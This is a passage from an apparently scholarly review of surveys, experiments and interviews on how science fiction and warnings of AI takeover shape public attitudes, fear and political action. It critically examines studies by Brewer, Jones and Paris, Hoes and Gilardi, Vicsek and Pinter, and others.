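Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. Gratification and dominance drew more concern, although the researchers had classed both as hopes. Uprising worried 45 per cent of respondents, slightly fewer than obsolescence or alienation. The uprising question was only about computers becoming more powerful than people, which could happen without a revolt. None of the eight questions was about surveillance.

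Most respondents, 61.8 per cent, did not think they could influence how AI develops. This resembles low political efficacy, a weak belief in one's ability to understand and influence politics. "Who is going to ask me?" one person wrote. Others said that they lacked the expertise, that companies would go ahead regardless, or that nobody could stop the technology now. Respondents' sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight ideas they had heard of, although stories about invincible machines might seem likely to encourage it. Some of this feeling may be realistic, since most individuals have little influence over any large industry. Cave and colleagues suggested testing whether stories that let people imagine taking part in AI's development would make them feel less powerless.

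Two American surveys from the spring of 2020 did ask about surveillance or gave people a chance to mention it. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues gave 1,222 people a list of things AI might be able to do. 532 people ticked "run surveillance on people" and 228 ticked "take over the world". People in their focus groups also raised bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday.

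Brewer and colleagues got the opposite order when they asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Fifty-six people mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, and 39 mentioned surveillance or Big Brother. The two results are compatible, because someone who ticks surveillance on a list may only be acknowledging something computers already do, and someone who thinks first of a takeover may not expect one. Both groups were also small, and nearly half the respondents gave neutral answers such as "robots" or "computers". About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people named *Terminator* or its computer, Skynet.

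That is weak support for the common belief that the *Terminator* films dominate how the public thinks about AI. But people do not always know where their ideas come from, and some of the 554 who mentioned robots may have had a film in mind. More answers mentioned dangers (13 per cent) than benefits (9 per cent), although news coverage put more weight on benefits. This fits what Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap, in which people find it easier to picture bad AI futures than good ones.

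Concern has risen since those surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Cultivation is supposed to work over years, so it cannot easily explain such a fast rise. The news coverage and personal use that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 are a likelier cause.

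Concern about AI also varies widely between countries. In Pew's international surveys of spring 2025, it was as low as 16 per cent in South Korea, even though people there also watch Hollywood films. But the question covers everything from job losses to bad customer service, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people expect a machine to rule them.

### Do heavy viewers fear AI more?

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked 1,541 adults how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. The answers correlated so closely that researchers combined them into a single score. The average was 1.93 on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The researchers also used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers, which classed 44 per cent as not afraid,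 30 per cent as slightly afraid, and 26 per cent as afraid or very afraid.

People who watched more science fiction scored higher on fear of AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income and employment. Cultivation theory would predict this if the stories were mostly frightening. But the correlation was only 0.06, and adding viewing to the other factors explained only a further 0.4 per cent of the variation in fear. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a heavier viewer would have about a 52 per cent chance of being more afraid than average, and a lighter viewer about 48 per cent. Fear of AI was much more strongly correlated with fear of drones (0.36) and fear of loneliness (0.25), which may be because some people are more fearful in general.

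Five years later, by contrast, a survey found more support for AI among science fiction fans. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67 per cent of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more AI development, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not watch it. Fans were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

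Brewer was also the lead author of the journal article on Americans' first thoughts about AI. It evidently used the same survey, since the dates, panel and funder match. The article measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who were alike in politics, religion, education, use of technology and several other respects, the association between watching science fiction and supporting AI was too small to distinguish from zero. Science fiction viewers were more likely than others to mention a science fiction story when asked about AI, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger or a benefit.

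The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Those who had followed technology news closely at the start had become more favourable towards AI than those who had not. Science fiction viewing predicted no overall change. Interviewing the same people twice provides better evidence than a single survey because it shows what happened after the viewing. But six months is a short time to look for a process that may take decades, and the views of long-time science fiction fans might have finished changing long before March 2020.

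Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI and whether they thought entertainment portrayed it realistically, rather than measuring how much they watched. People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to think it could carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news.

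The paper also reports that people who found the portrayals realistic were more likely to think AI could take over the world, but its figures do not support this. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (about 24 per cent) thought a takeover was possible, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who did not find them realistic. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 19 times in 100, whereas the paper gives the figure as 5 in 1,000.

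The same people were more optimistic, though. Among respondents who gave a definite view of AI's future, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, against 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. Respondents may have had different films in mind. More than half considered *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, a realistic portrayal of AI, but only 35 per cent said the same of the *Terminator* films. When asked what images came to mind, more people chose helpful robots than killer robots.

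In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were also more supportive of copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable, neither of which is possible yet. Fiction about copied minds is often horrifying. One episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, for example, shows a copied mind being electrocuted again and again. Overall film and television viewing was not linked to support for either technology, which suggests that the enthusiasm is specific to science fiction. But the researchers surveyed people only once, and people who were already enthusiastic about such technologies may have chosen to watch science fiction.

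### Why the surveys disagree

Self-selection could explain much of the gap in the Delaware figures. Suppose that 75 per cent of technology enthusiasts and 50 per cent of everyone else want more AI development, whatever they watch. If 68 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers are enthusiasts but only 20 per cent of non-viewers are, support will be 67 per cent among the viewers and 55 per cent among the non-viewers. These match the published figures, even though science fiction has changed nobody's mind in this example. The same survey found an equally large gap, 63 per cent against 51 per cent, between users of voice assistants such as Siri and non-users. Few would conclude that using Siri had persuaded people to support AI research.

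The adjustments in the journal article are meant to deal with this problem, but they can also hide a real effect. Suppose a teenager starts reading technology news because of *Star Trek*, and the news makes them fond of AI. Comparing only people who read the same amount of technology news removes this influence of the series from the results. The true association between viewing and support could therefore lie between the raw gap of 12 points and the adjusted figure of almost nothing.

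The surveys also measured different attitudes. The Chapman Survey asked about fear, while the Delaware survey asked whether the country should develop more AI. A person can fear a technology and still want it, perhaps because she thinks it will cure diseases or would rather her own country built it first. Frequent viewers may expect more powerful AI than other people do, which could make them slightly more afraid and also more eager. If so, the two results do not conflict. Women in the Chapman Survey were a little more afraid than men, yet in the British survey more men than women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. The group that knew the story better was therefore less afraid, although a comparison across two countries is only suggestive.

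Another problem is that survey questions group very different stories together. The Chapman Survey used a single question about films and programmes involving science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a devoted fan of vampire romances would have counted as heavily exposed. Even a question limited to science fiction combines HAL with R2-D2, the loyal robot of *Star Wars*. If every hostile machine made viewers two points less favourable to AI and every friendly one made them two points more favourable, the effects would cancel out in people who watched equal numbers of each. A survey would then show no effect of viewing, even though each film had changed viewers' attitudes. When Young and Carpenter (2018) asked specifically about frightening films with armed AI, heavy viewers of these films were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

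Following technology news and discussing technology may matter as well. In Brewer's second round of interviews, regular science fiction viewers who also followed technology news closely had a predicted support score of 2.89 out of 4, compared with 2.30 for people who followed the news as closely but did not watch the genre. Among people who never followed such news, viewing made little difference. By contrast, regular viewers who often discussed technology with friends and family scored lower (1.77) than those who never discussed it (2.65).

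Brewer and colleagues suggested that the mostly positive news made friendly machines seem more believable and hostile ones less so, while people talked more about the hostile ones because they are more dramatic. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. In total, these combined effects explained less than an additional one per cent of the variation in support, and the figures describe people at the extremes of the scale, so the findings justify another study but are not firm.

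None of these surveys asked how the stories ended. Someone who had seen twenty films in which people defeat a machine would report watching as much science fiction as someone who had seen twenty in which the machine wins. Both might fear AI but have very different ideas about whether anyone could stop it. A survey could ask people which films they remember and whether the humans won.

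## Experiments on what such fiction does to its audience

An experimenter can decide who sees which story and how it ends, while a survey can only compare people who chose different films. Critics say that frightening fiction and warnings about AI scare the public into opposing useful technology, distract people from the harm AI already does, and breed fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will make a difference. Researchers have tested the first two claims in studies about AI. The best evidence on the third comes from studies of dystopian fiction in which people rebel against human rulers.

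### Dystopias in which people rebel

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*, two series of novels and films popular with young adults. In *The Hunger Games*, a rich capital forces children from the districts it has defeated to kill one another on television. In *Divergent*, a city sorts people into factions at sixteen, and officials implant tracking devices that can also control minds.

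People in the dystopian groups read about 1,700 words from the opening of one of the novels and watched 16 to 18 minutes of clips from its films. The passage from *The Hunger Games* is bleak about resistance. Its heroine, Katniss, worries about being overheard even in the middle of nowhere and reflects on "how little chance we would stand of surviving another rebellion". The clips are much more hopeful. Katniss exchanges fire with government planes and calls on the population to rebel, and her admirers bomb a dam. The *Divergent* clips end with the heroine, Tris, defeating an official who was about to use mind control to commit a mass killing.

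The first experiment, in April 2015, used 272 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Jones and Paris randomly assigned them to *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* or a control group that answered the questions before seeing anything. The second used 408 students from 28 American colleges and replaced *Divergent* with violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-chase films. The third used 293 students at one university, and its comparison group read and watched news about protests in Thailand.

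Everyone rated how justified various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table combines the *Hunger Games* groups and the control groups from all three experiments, 550 people in total.

| Action | *Hunger Games* | Control | Difference (before rounding the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 | 6 |
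| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 | 5 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 | 7 |

The difference for armed rebellion has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. Even after the clips, the average answer was much closer to "never" than to "always". Views of civil disobedience did not change, perhaps because most people already thought it justified. *Divergent*, whose tracking implants bring it closer to total surveillance, had a similar effect. Its viewers rated armed rebellion 24 on average, compared with 13 in the control group.

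Violent images alone do not seem to explain the change. The *Fast and Furious* clips contained nearly six minutes of crashes and fistfights, about a minute less violence than the *Hunger Games* clips. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, Jones and Paris said that *Fast and Furious* viewers were not significantly more willing than the control group to justify violence. In the same experiment, *Hunger Games* viewers rated armed rebellion at 31, compared with 22 in the control group.

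The results of the third experiment are less clear. *Hunger Games* viewers rated violent protest at 30 and armed rebellion at 29, while the students who followed the Thai news rated both at 23. But the control group, which saw nothing, gave ratings of 25 and 24, so the story raised the ratings by only about five points. Neither increase was statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which test for change in only one direction and make significance easier to reach. The comparison involved just 155 people and had a margin of error of about eight points, so the results are also consistent with the larger effects in the first two experiments.

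The Thai protests were an imperfect match for the film. The articles told students that Thailand's government had been democratically elected and had strong support among the rural poor, and that many of its opponents came from the urban elite. The film's government makes children kill one another, so it is much more obviously unjust. The news also inspired students less, with an average rating of 18 out of 100 compared with 45 for the film. The experiment therefore shows that this story had more effect than this news report, but not that fiction generally has more effect than fact.

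Participants in the third experiment also rated how effective each kind of action is against injustice, which matters more for stories about hopeless resistance. *Hunger Games* viewers rated violent action 41 out of 100 and the control group rated it 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the film may have made rebellion seem more justified without making it seem more likely to succeed.

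The experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* found no sign that dystopian fiction reduces political trust and efficacy, which the paper describes as the conventional wisdom. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 among *Hunger Games* viewers and 37 in the control groups. Jones and Paris measured political efficacy only in the third experiment. Viewers scored 69 for confidence in their own ability to take part in politics, against 68 in the control group, and 57 for the belief that government responds to people like them, against 53. The margins of error do not rule out a fall of four or five points on either measure, but a large fall is unlikely.

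When Jones and Paris asked participants what the study was for, only two out of 973 guessed a hypothesis correctly and another 52 came close, which makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A more serious limit is that everyone answered immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Jones and Paris thought dystopian fiction very unlikely to send people into the streets without other causes, such as widespread grievances.

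Before the experiments, they also held focus groups with school and college students, some of whom said these stories showed that ordinary people could "challenge the status quo". Readers could reasonably take that lesson from Katniss's story, but they might take a different one from Winston Smith's in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Do killer robots frighten the public?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with ideas from films. Ed Finn, who also worked on the 2023 analysis of AI stories, wrote in the *New York Times* that such stories encourage a dangerous way of thinking about AI.

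The survey in which Young and Carpenter linked heavy viewing of science fiction to opposition to autonomous weapons also included two experiments. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half got the question about science fiction first, and the other half got it last. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They reported in Good Authority that neither the reminder of science fiction nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

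Among people who had seen many of the films, however, opposition to the weapons was stronger when the film questions came first. This is better evidence of influence than the link with heavy viewing, because Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions. But these people were a small part of the sample, and misleading results are more likely to occur by chance in small groups.

Carpenter had earlier found that the label made no difference to support for a ban campaign either. She argued that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening, and that campaigners are expressing a concern people already have. A survey she described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* found the strongest opposition among the highly educated, the well-informed and members of the military. These groups seem unlikely to have got their views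 mainly from *The Terminator*. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition, few mentioned science fiction.

Context can still change people's answers. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if her own survey had described weapons that turned on their masters. They disagree about which question measures what the public thinks. But if a few sentences about military necessity can change opinions, the finding that the words "killer robots" did not change them is more informative.

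These null results are weaker evidence about films than about slogans. With 500 people in each group, and about half of them opposed to the weapons, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four points. It also reminded people of films they had already seen. If thirty years of the *Terminator* series had made the whole country more suspicious of armed robots, both groups would have been equally suspicious.

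Factual information can also make people want to stop AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that people who read about the use of AI to deceive voters became significantly more likely to support a complete halt to AI development and use. Even without this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats in the control group supported a ban. A true report can frighten people as much as a film, so whether such information counts as scaremongering depends on whether it is accurate and gives a fair picture of how common the deception is.

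### A whole film, and two weeks later

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film. They assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about the inventor of a time machine. They questioned the students again about two weeks later.

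Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what a robot carer might do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and almost all of it remained after two weeks. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot or to let one look after a relative. The film raised willingness by an estimated 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a sizeable effect.

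Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. In their analysis, students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted their own principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The film did make students' idea of the robots clearer, but the other two links are only correlations. Students who already liked the idea of robot carers might have found them easier to imagine and been more willing to use them, whichever film they saw.

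The robot in this film is also friendly. Appel and colleagues acknowledged that a story about dangerous technology could have more negative results. *Colossus* might likewise give viewers a lasting picture of how a computer could take control, but the experiment doesn't show whether that picture would make them want to resist such a computer.

### Do warnings of doom distract people?

The distraction charge is mostly about warnings that AI could destroy humanity, which critics often compare to science fiction. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. In a Scientific American article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also argued for concentrating on present harms, and criticised how much AI research the industry funds.

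Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives do distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. All three ran in the United States, and the second also ran in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about the risk of AI catastrophe, the harms AI already causes, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

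The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not moving. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people think AI slightly more capable, by 0.18 points, of causing present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If the distraction charge were right, these readers should have become less worried about such harms.

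One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If none were true and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about three or four would appear to be confirmed. After a correction for this problem, the result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment repeated the question with a larger sample and found a small, insignificant difference in the opposite direction.

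Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The participants read headlines with no characters or plot, so the experiments do not show how fiction affects its audience. Hoes still described the warnings as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but called the phrase inappropriate. A two-hour film might hold people's attention longer than five headlines, but people might also dismiss it more easily as entertainment.

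The charge of distraction is harder to test for governments and funders. People can worry more about everything at once, but an agency with ten inspectors must choose how many look for biased hiring software and how many examine the most powerful models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

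*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the institutional argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly makes AI seem more powerful, this attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. The paper questions each step. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment need not mean less attention to bias. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms. To measure that distraction, researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and laws over several years.

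### Would a hopeless ending make people give up?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a story in which humans resist an AI and fail makes people fatalistic. Katniss and Tris fight human rulers with some success, and the headlines about catastrophe do not describe anyone trying to prevent it. The title of a 2017 conference paper by Paris and Jones, "When, How, and Why Do Portrayals of Dark Times Deactivate the Public?", implies that some portrayals do, but the experiments they published the following year tested stories of rebellion.

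In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction motivate people poorly. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth out of six.

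This method forces people to choose, so it ranks the messages but does not measure the effect of each one. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade more people to sign a petition than no message at all. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not record whether anyone took action. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public.

Trippenbach and colleagues thought messages about extinction did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They suggested that underestimating exponential growth weakens scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and that Hollywood films lead people to associate a takeover with superhero villains. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. Fatalism is another possible explanation. A more convincing story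 may help people who cannot imagine a takeover, but people who already think one is inevitable may need to hear about ways to prevent it.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI supplied the structure and physical detail of a personal future scenario, and participants added their own viewpoint and feelings. It reports that this helped them imagine a particular event, but some rejected a specific claim in the scenario or refused to believe that the event could be so large. The scenarios may also have changed attitudes more where people had less settled opinions. Many people have never thought about how to resist a superintelligence, so a single story might affect them considerably, unless they dismiss the idea as absurd.

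An experiment has to distinguish fatalism from disbelief, because both could make people less willing to act, but they would affect answers to other questions differently.

| Response to a hopeless ending | Chance of a takeover seems | Preventing one seems | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Higher | Still possible | Rises |
| Fatalism | Unchanged or higher | Less possible | Falls |
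| Disbelief | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged | Unchanged or lower |

The question about prevention should be kept separate from the one about overthrowing a machine that already rules. A reader of *Colossus* might conclude that nobody could defeat such a computer, so people must never build it. This reader's answer about overthrowing the computer would look fatalistic, even though the reader had taken the story as a warning. Marks, who called *Nineteen Eighty-Four* an activating book, expects readers to respond this way.

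*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a general approach that could help study these effects. Researchers simulate a technology that does not yet exist, assign people at random to controlled versions of that future, and measure their attitudes and behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues think scientists have avoided such work because of serious doubts about its validity. People who read about an imaginary machine may not behave as they would under a real one. This is less of a problem for a study of fiction, because the researchers want to know the effect of the story itself.

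A good experiment would give four groups of readers different versions of a story about people trying to disarm an all-seeing AI. In the first version, they succeed. In the second, they fail because the AI has foreseen everything, and in the third, they fail because they ignored an earlier chance to stop it. The fourth ends before the outcome is known. A fifth group would read an unrelated story of about the same length. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether readers become fatalistic because of the defeat itself or because it seemed unavoidable. The experiment should also use more than one basic story, since a result might depend on a particular character or a badly written scene.

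The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, the number in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, about 200 people per group would give an ordinary two-tailed test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a seven-point difference, the size of the effect Jones and Paris found on attitudes to armed rebellion. The same chance of detecting a three-point difference would require about 1,100 people per group, or 5,500 for all five groups, which is about half the number in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

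The researchers should also measure what people do. They could let participants donate part of their payment to a group that supports or opposes AI regulation, and ask whether they want to write to a politician. They should repeat the questions weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did, because an ending that depresses people for an hour might make them more determined after they have discussed it with friends.

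Fatalism might also depend on what people expect of one another. To test this, researchers could have ten participants play a game after finishing the story. Each would receive five dollars and decide privately whether to stake it on a joint plan. If at least six joined, the plan would pay everyone ten dollars; otherwise, those who joined would lose their stake. Before deciding, each participant would guess how many others would join. If readers of the hopeless ending expected fewer partners and kept their money, the story would have weakened cooperation even among people who wanted the plan to succeed.

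## How people use these stories in conversation and politics

Outside experiments, people choose which stories to bring up. A student in an interview or a president at a meeting may use a film to express a fear or to make someone else's fear look silly.

### The imagination gap

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) drew on interviews with 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 liked science fiction. Half the students gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025, after the release of ChatGPT.

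The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected. Someone can describe a robot war in detail and still think it will never happen, so answers to a single question about the future of AI could mix forecasts with remembered plots. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not expect anything like them.

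Students readily came up with bad futures, and in about a third of the interviews they used a film title in place of a description. One student, when asked for a bad future, said only "Like the Matrix!" Students could use this shorthand without having seen the film. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it.

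Another student imagined everything in flames, a war between humans and robots, and perhaps a robot dictatorship with people living in smaller communities. Even in this worst case, people fight back, as in the *Terminator* films. Vicsek and Pinter list uprising, dictatorship, uselessness and alienation among the students' themes, but do not mention surveillance. Their interviews are therefore better evidence of how people imagine a war with machines than of how they imagine surveillance by them.

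Students described good futures much more vaguely than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would wash the dishes. Only a few named a film with anything positive in it, and one of those was *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth. Some borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. Students often imagined bad futures with different rulers and ways of life, but most of their good futures were today's society with better technology.

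Vicsek and Pinter attribute this imagination gap to films, which provide ready-made plots for disaster and very few for success. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy has less drama. The interviews show the gap clearly in this group, but they are weaker evidence that films caused it. Bad futures may be easier to describe whatever people have watched, because a single failure can ruin a society, while a good society needs many things to go right. Researchers could test this by asking the same students about a subject with few films, such as the future of pensions. If their good futures were just as vague there, films would be a less likely explanation.

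The students expected milder futures than the ones they could imagine. Most thought science fiction exaggerated problems that were partly real, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. They usually placed the darkest possibilities 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they had become more favourable to AI. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people will put off thinking about a danger that seems so distant, or dismiss a real problem because it sounds like a film. They also argue that people who cannot picture a good future will find it harder to work for one. These concerns are reasonable, but the interviews did not test whether students with vaguer hopes were less active in politics.

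Several students in the first group had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. Many in the second group had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, so they could draw on experience as well as films when they thought about AI. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The first group had often assumed that a machine could not produce real art, but this assumption had largely disappeared by 2024. Some students thought fluent chatbots made the films more believable, while others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were. Using AI did little to broaden the good futures that students imagined, which tended to extend what their software could already do. Personal use may not explain all of the change, because the two groups contained different people and AI was in the news far more by the second round.

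### Illustration more than belief

People in Britain had used fiction in much the same way when they talked about other technologies. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) reports on 20 focus groups in which 133 people in England and Wales discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). The participants named more than 40 relevant books and films. But when they explained why a frightening plot might come true, they pointed to real events, such as the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, the atomic bomb and the invasion of Iraq.

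Nanotechnology had the closest links to films and television but caused the least concern. GM crops caused the most, although people could hardly think of any fiction about them, and one man resorted to "Jack and the Beanstalk". They worried about what they were eating, the power of large companies such as Monsanto, and having had no say. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, and these differ in many other ways. For example, everyone eats, but few people knowingly come across nanotechnology. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that fiction is the main source of public fear.

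Participants could also use fiction to mock a fear. A woman called Olive laughed at the phrase "Franken foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Many took the hopeful parts of science fiction more seriously. They recalled that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and looked forward to vehicles that would end parking problems. In the Hungarian interviews, by contrast, the bad futures were the vivid ones, but both groups mainly hoped for convenience and better medicine. Neither study found that fiction had given many people a picture of a better-governed society.

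One British group, made up of Muslim women, connected fiction with surveillance. They recalled science fiction technology that could identify people on sight, and related it to the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They feared that nanotechnology would serve a "Big Brother" state, a danger they had seen in films and found believable because of how they had been treated. They were the only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology.

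Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and got their idea of cloning from films, so they expected a clone to be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and even blink at the same moment. After Kitzinger explained the science, they decided that films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them.

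### Filling gaps in technical knowledge

That group relied on films because it had little other information. Researchers can test this kind of learning better in computer security, because they can compare what people believe with how computers work. Fulton, Gelles and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Entertainment Media on Mental Models of Computer Security*, interviewed 19 people from the Washington area, most of whom had little technical background. They first asked what the participants knew about hackers and encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Then they showed six clips from films and television and asked how realistic each was.

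In the clip from *Sneakers* (1992), a man with a chip that can decrypt anything breaks into the systems that run the power grid and air traffic control within a minute. Most participants found this highly plausible. One said she had learned what encryption was from the clip and believed that a code for breaking most other codes really existed. Another saw no limit to what hackers could do. Someone who believes this may not bother with precautions that would stop most real attackers. An all-powerful machine in a film could discourage people in the same way, although Fulton and colleagues did not ask about AI.

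In a scene from the television series *NCIS*, two investigators type on one keyboard to fight off a hacker, until a colleague unplugs the computer. None of the 19 participants said the shared keyboard was unrealistic, and several thought unplugging the computer was a sensible fix, though it would not undo the damage or recover anything the hacker had already copied.

Participants who could not judge the technical content looked for other signs of realism. Twelve took incomprehensible jargon as evidence that a character was an expert, and twelve distrusted anything that looked too quick or easy. They also compared the clips with their existing beliefs, some of which came from earlier films. Fulton and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which an error looks more realistic each time a film repeats it.

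Participants also learned useful things from these stories, or had them confirmed, such as the danger of opening suspicious emails. But they judged the clips right after watching them, and the researchers did not observe how anyone protected a computer at home. The study's 19 participants are enough to identify misconceptions but too few to show how common they are. An earlier American survey that the paper cites gives a rough idea of how widely people learn from fiction. In that survey, 67.5 per cent of respondents named the media as a source of security knowledge, and a quarter of those, or about 17 per cent of the whole sample, mentioned fictional stories.

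Together, the three studies suggest that people rely on fiction most for subjects where they have little experience or news to compare it with. Rule by an all-seeing machine is an extreme case.

### Campaigners and killer robots

Fiction can influence politics without directly causing a decision. Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* lists several weaker effects that international relations scholars have proposed. An "informing" effect gives people general knowledge that they bring to political questions. An "enabling" effect makes a policy more appealing by supplying a metaphor for it. A "naturalizing" effect makes a political idea seem familiar because people have already met something like it in a story.

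Charli Carpenter studied such effects among campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates and attended important campaign events. Her earlier piece for Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), describes the campaign's history and disputes the idea that campaigners got their cause from Hollywood. A network of scientists and philosophers raised the alarm in 2009 because they doubted that robots could tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. When they asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because of the hype around the subject, fearing that people would see it as science fiction. The films had therefore delayed the campaign at this stage, and it began only in April 2013.

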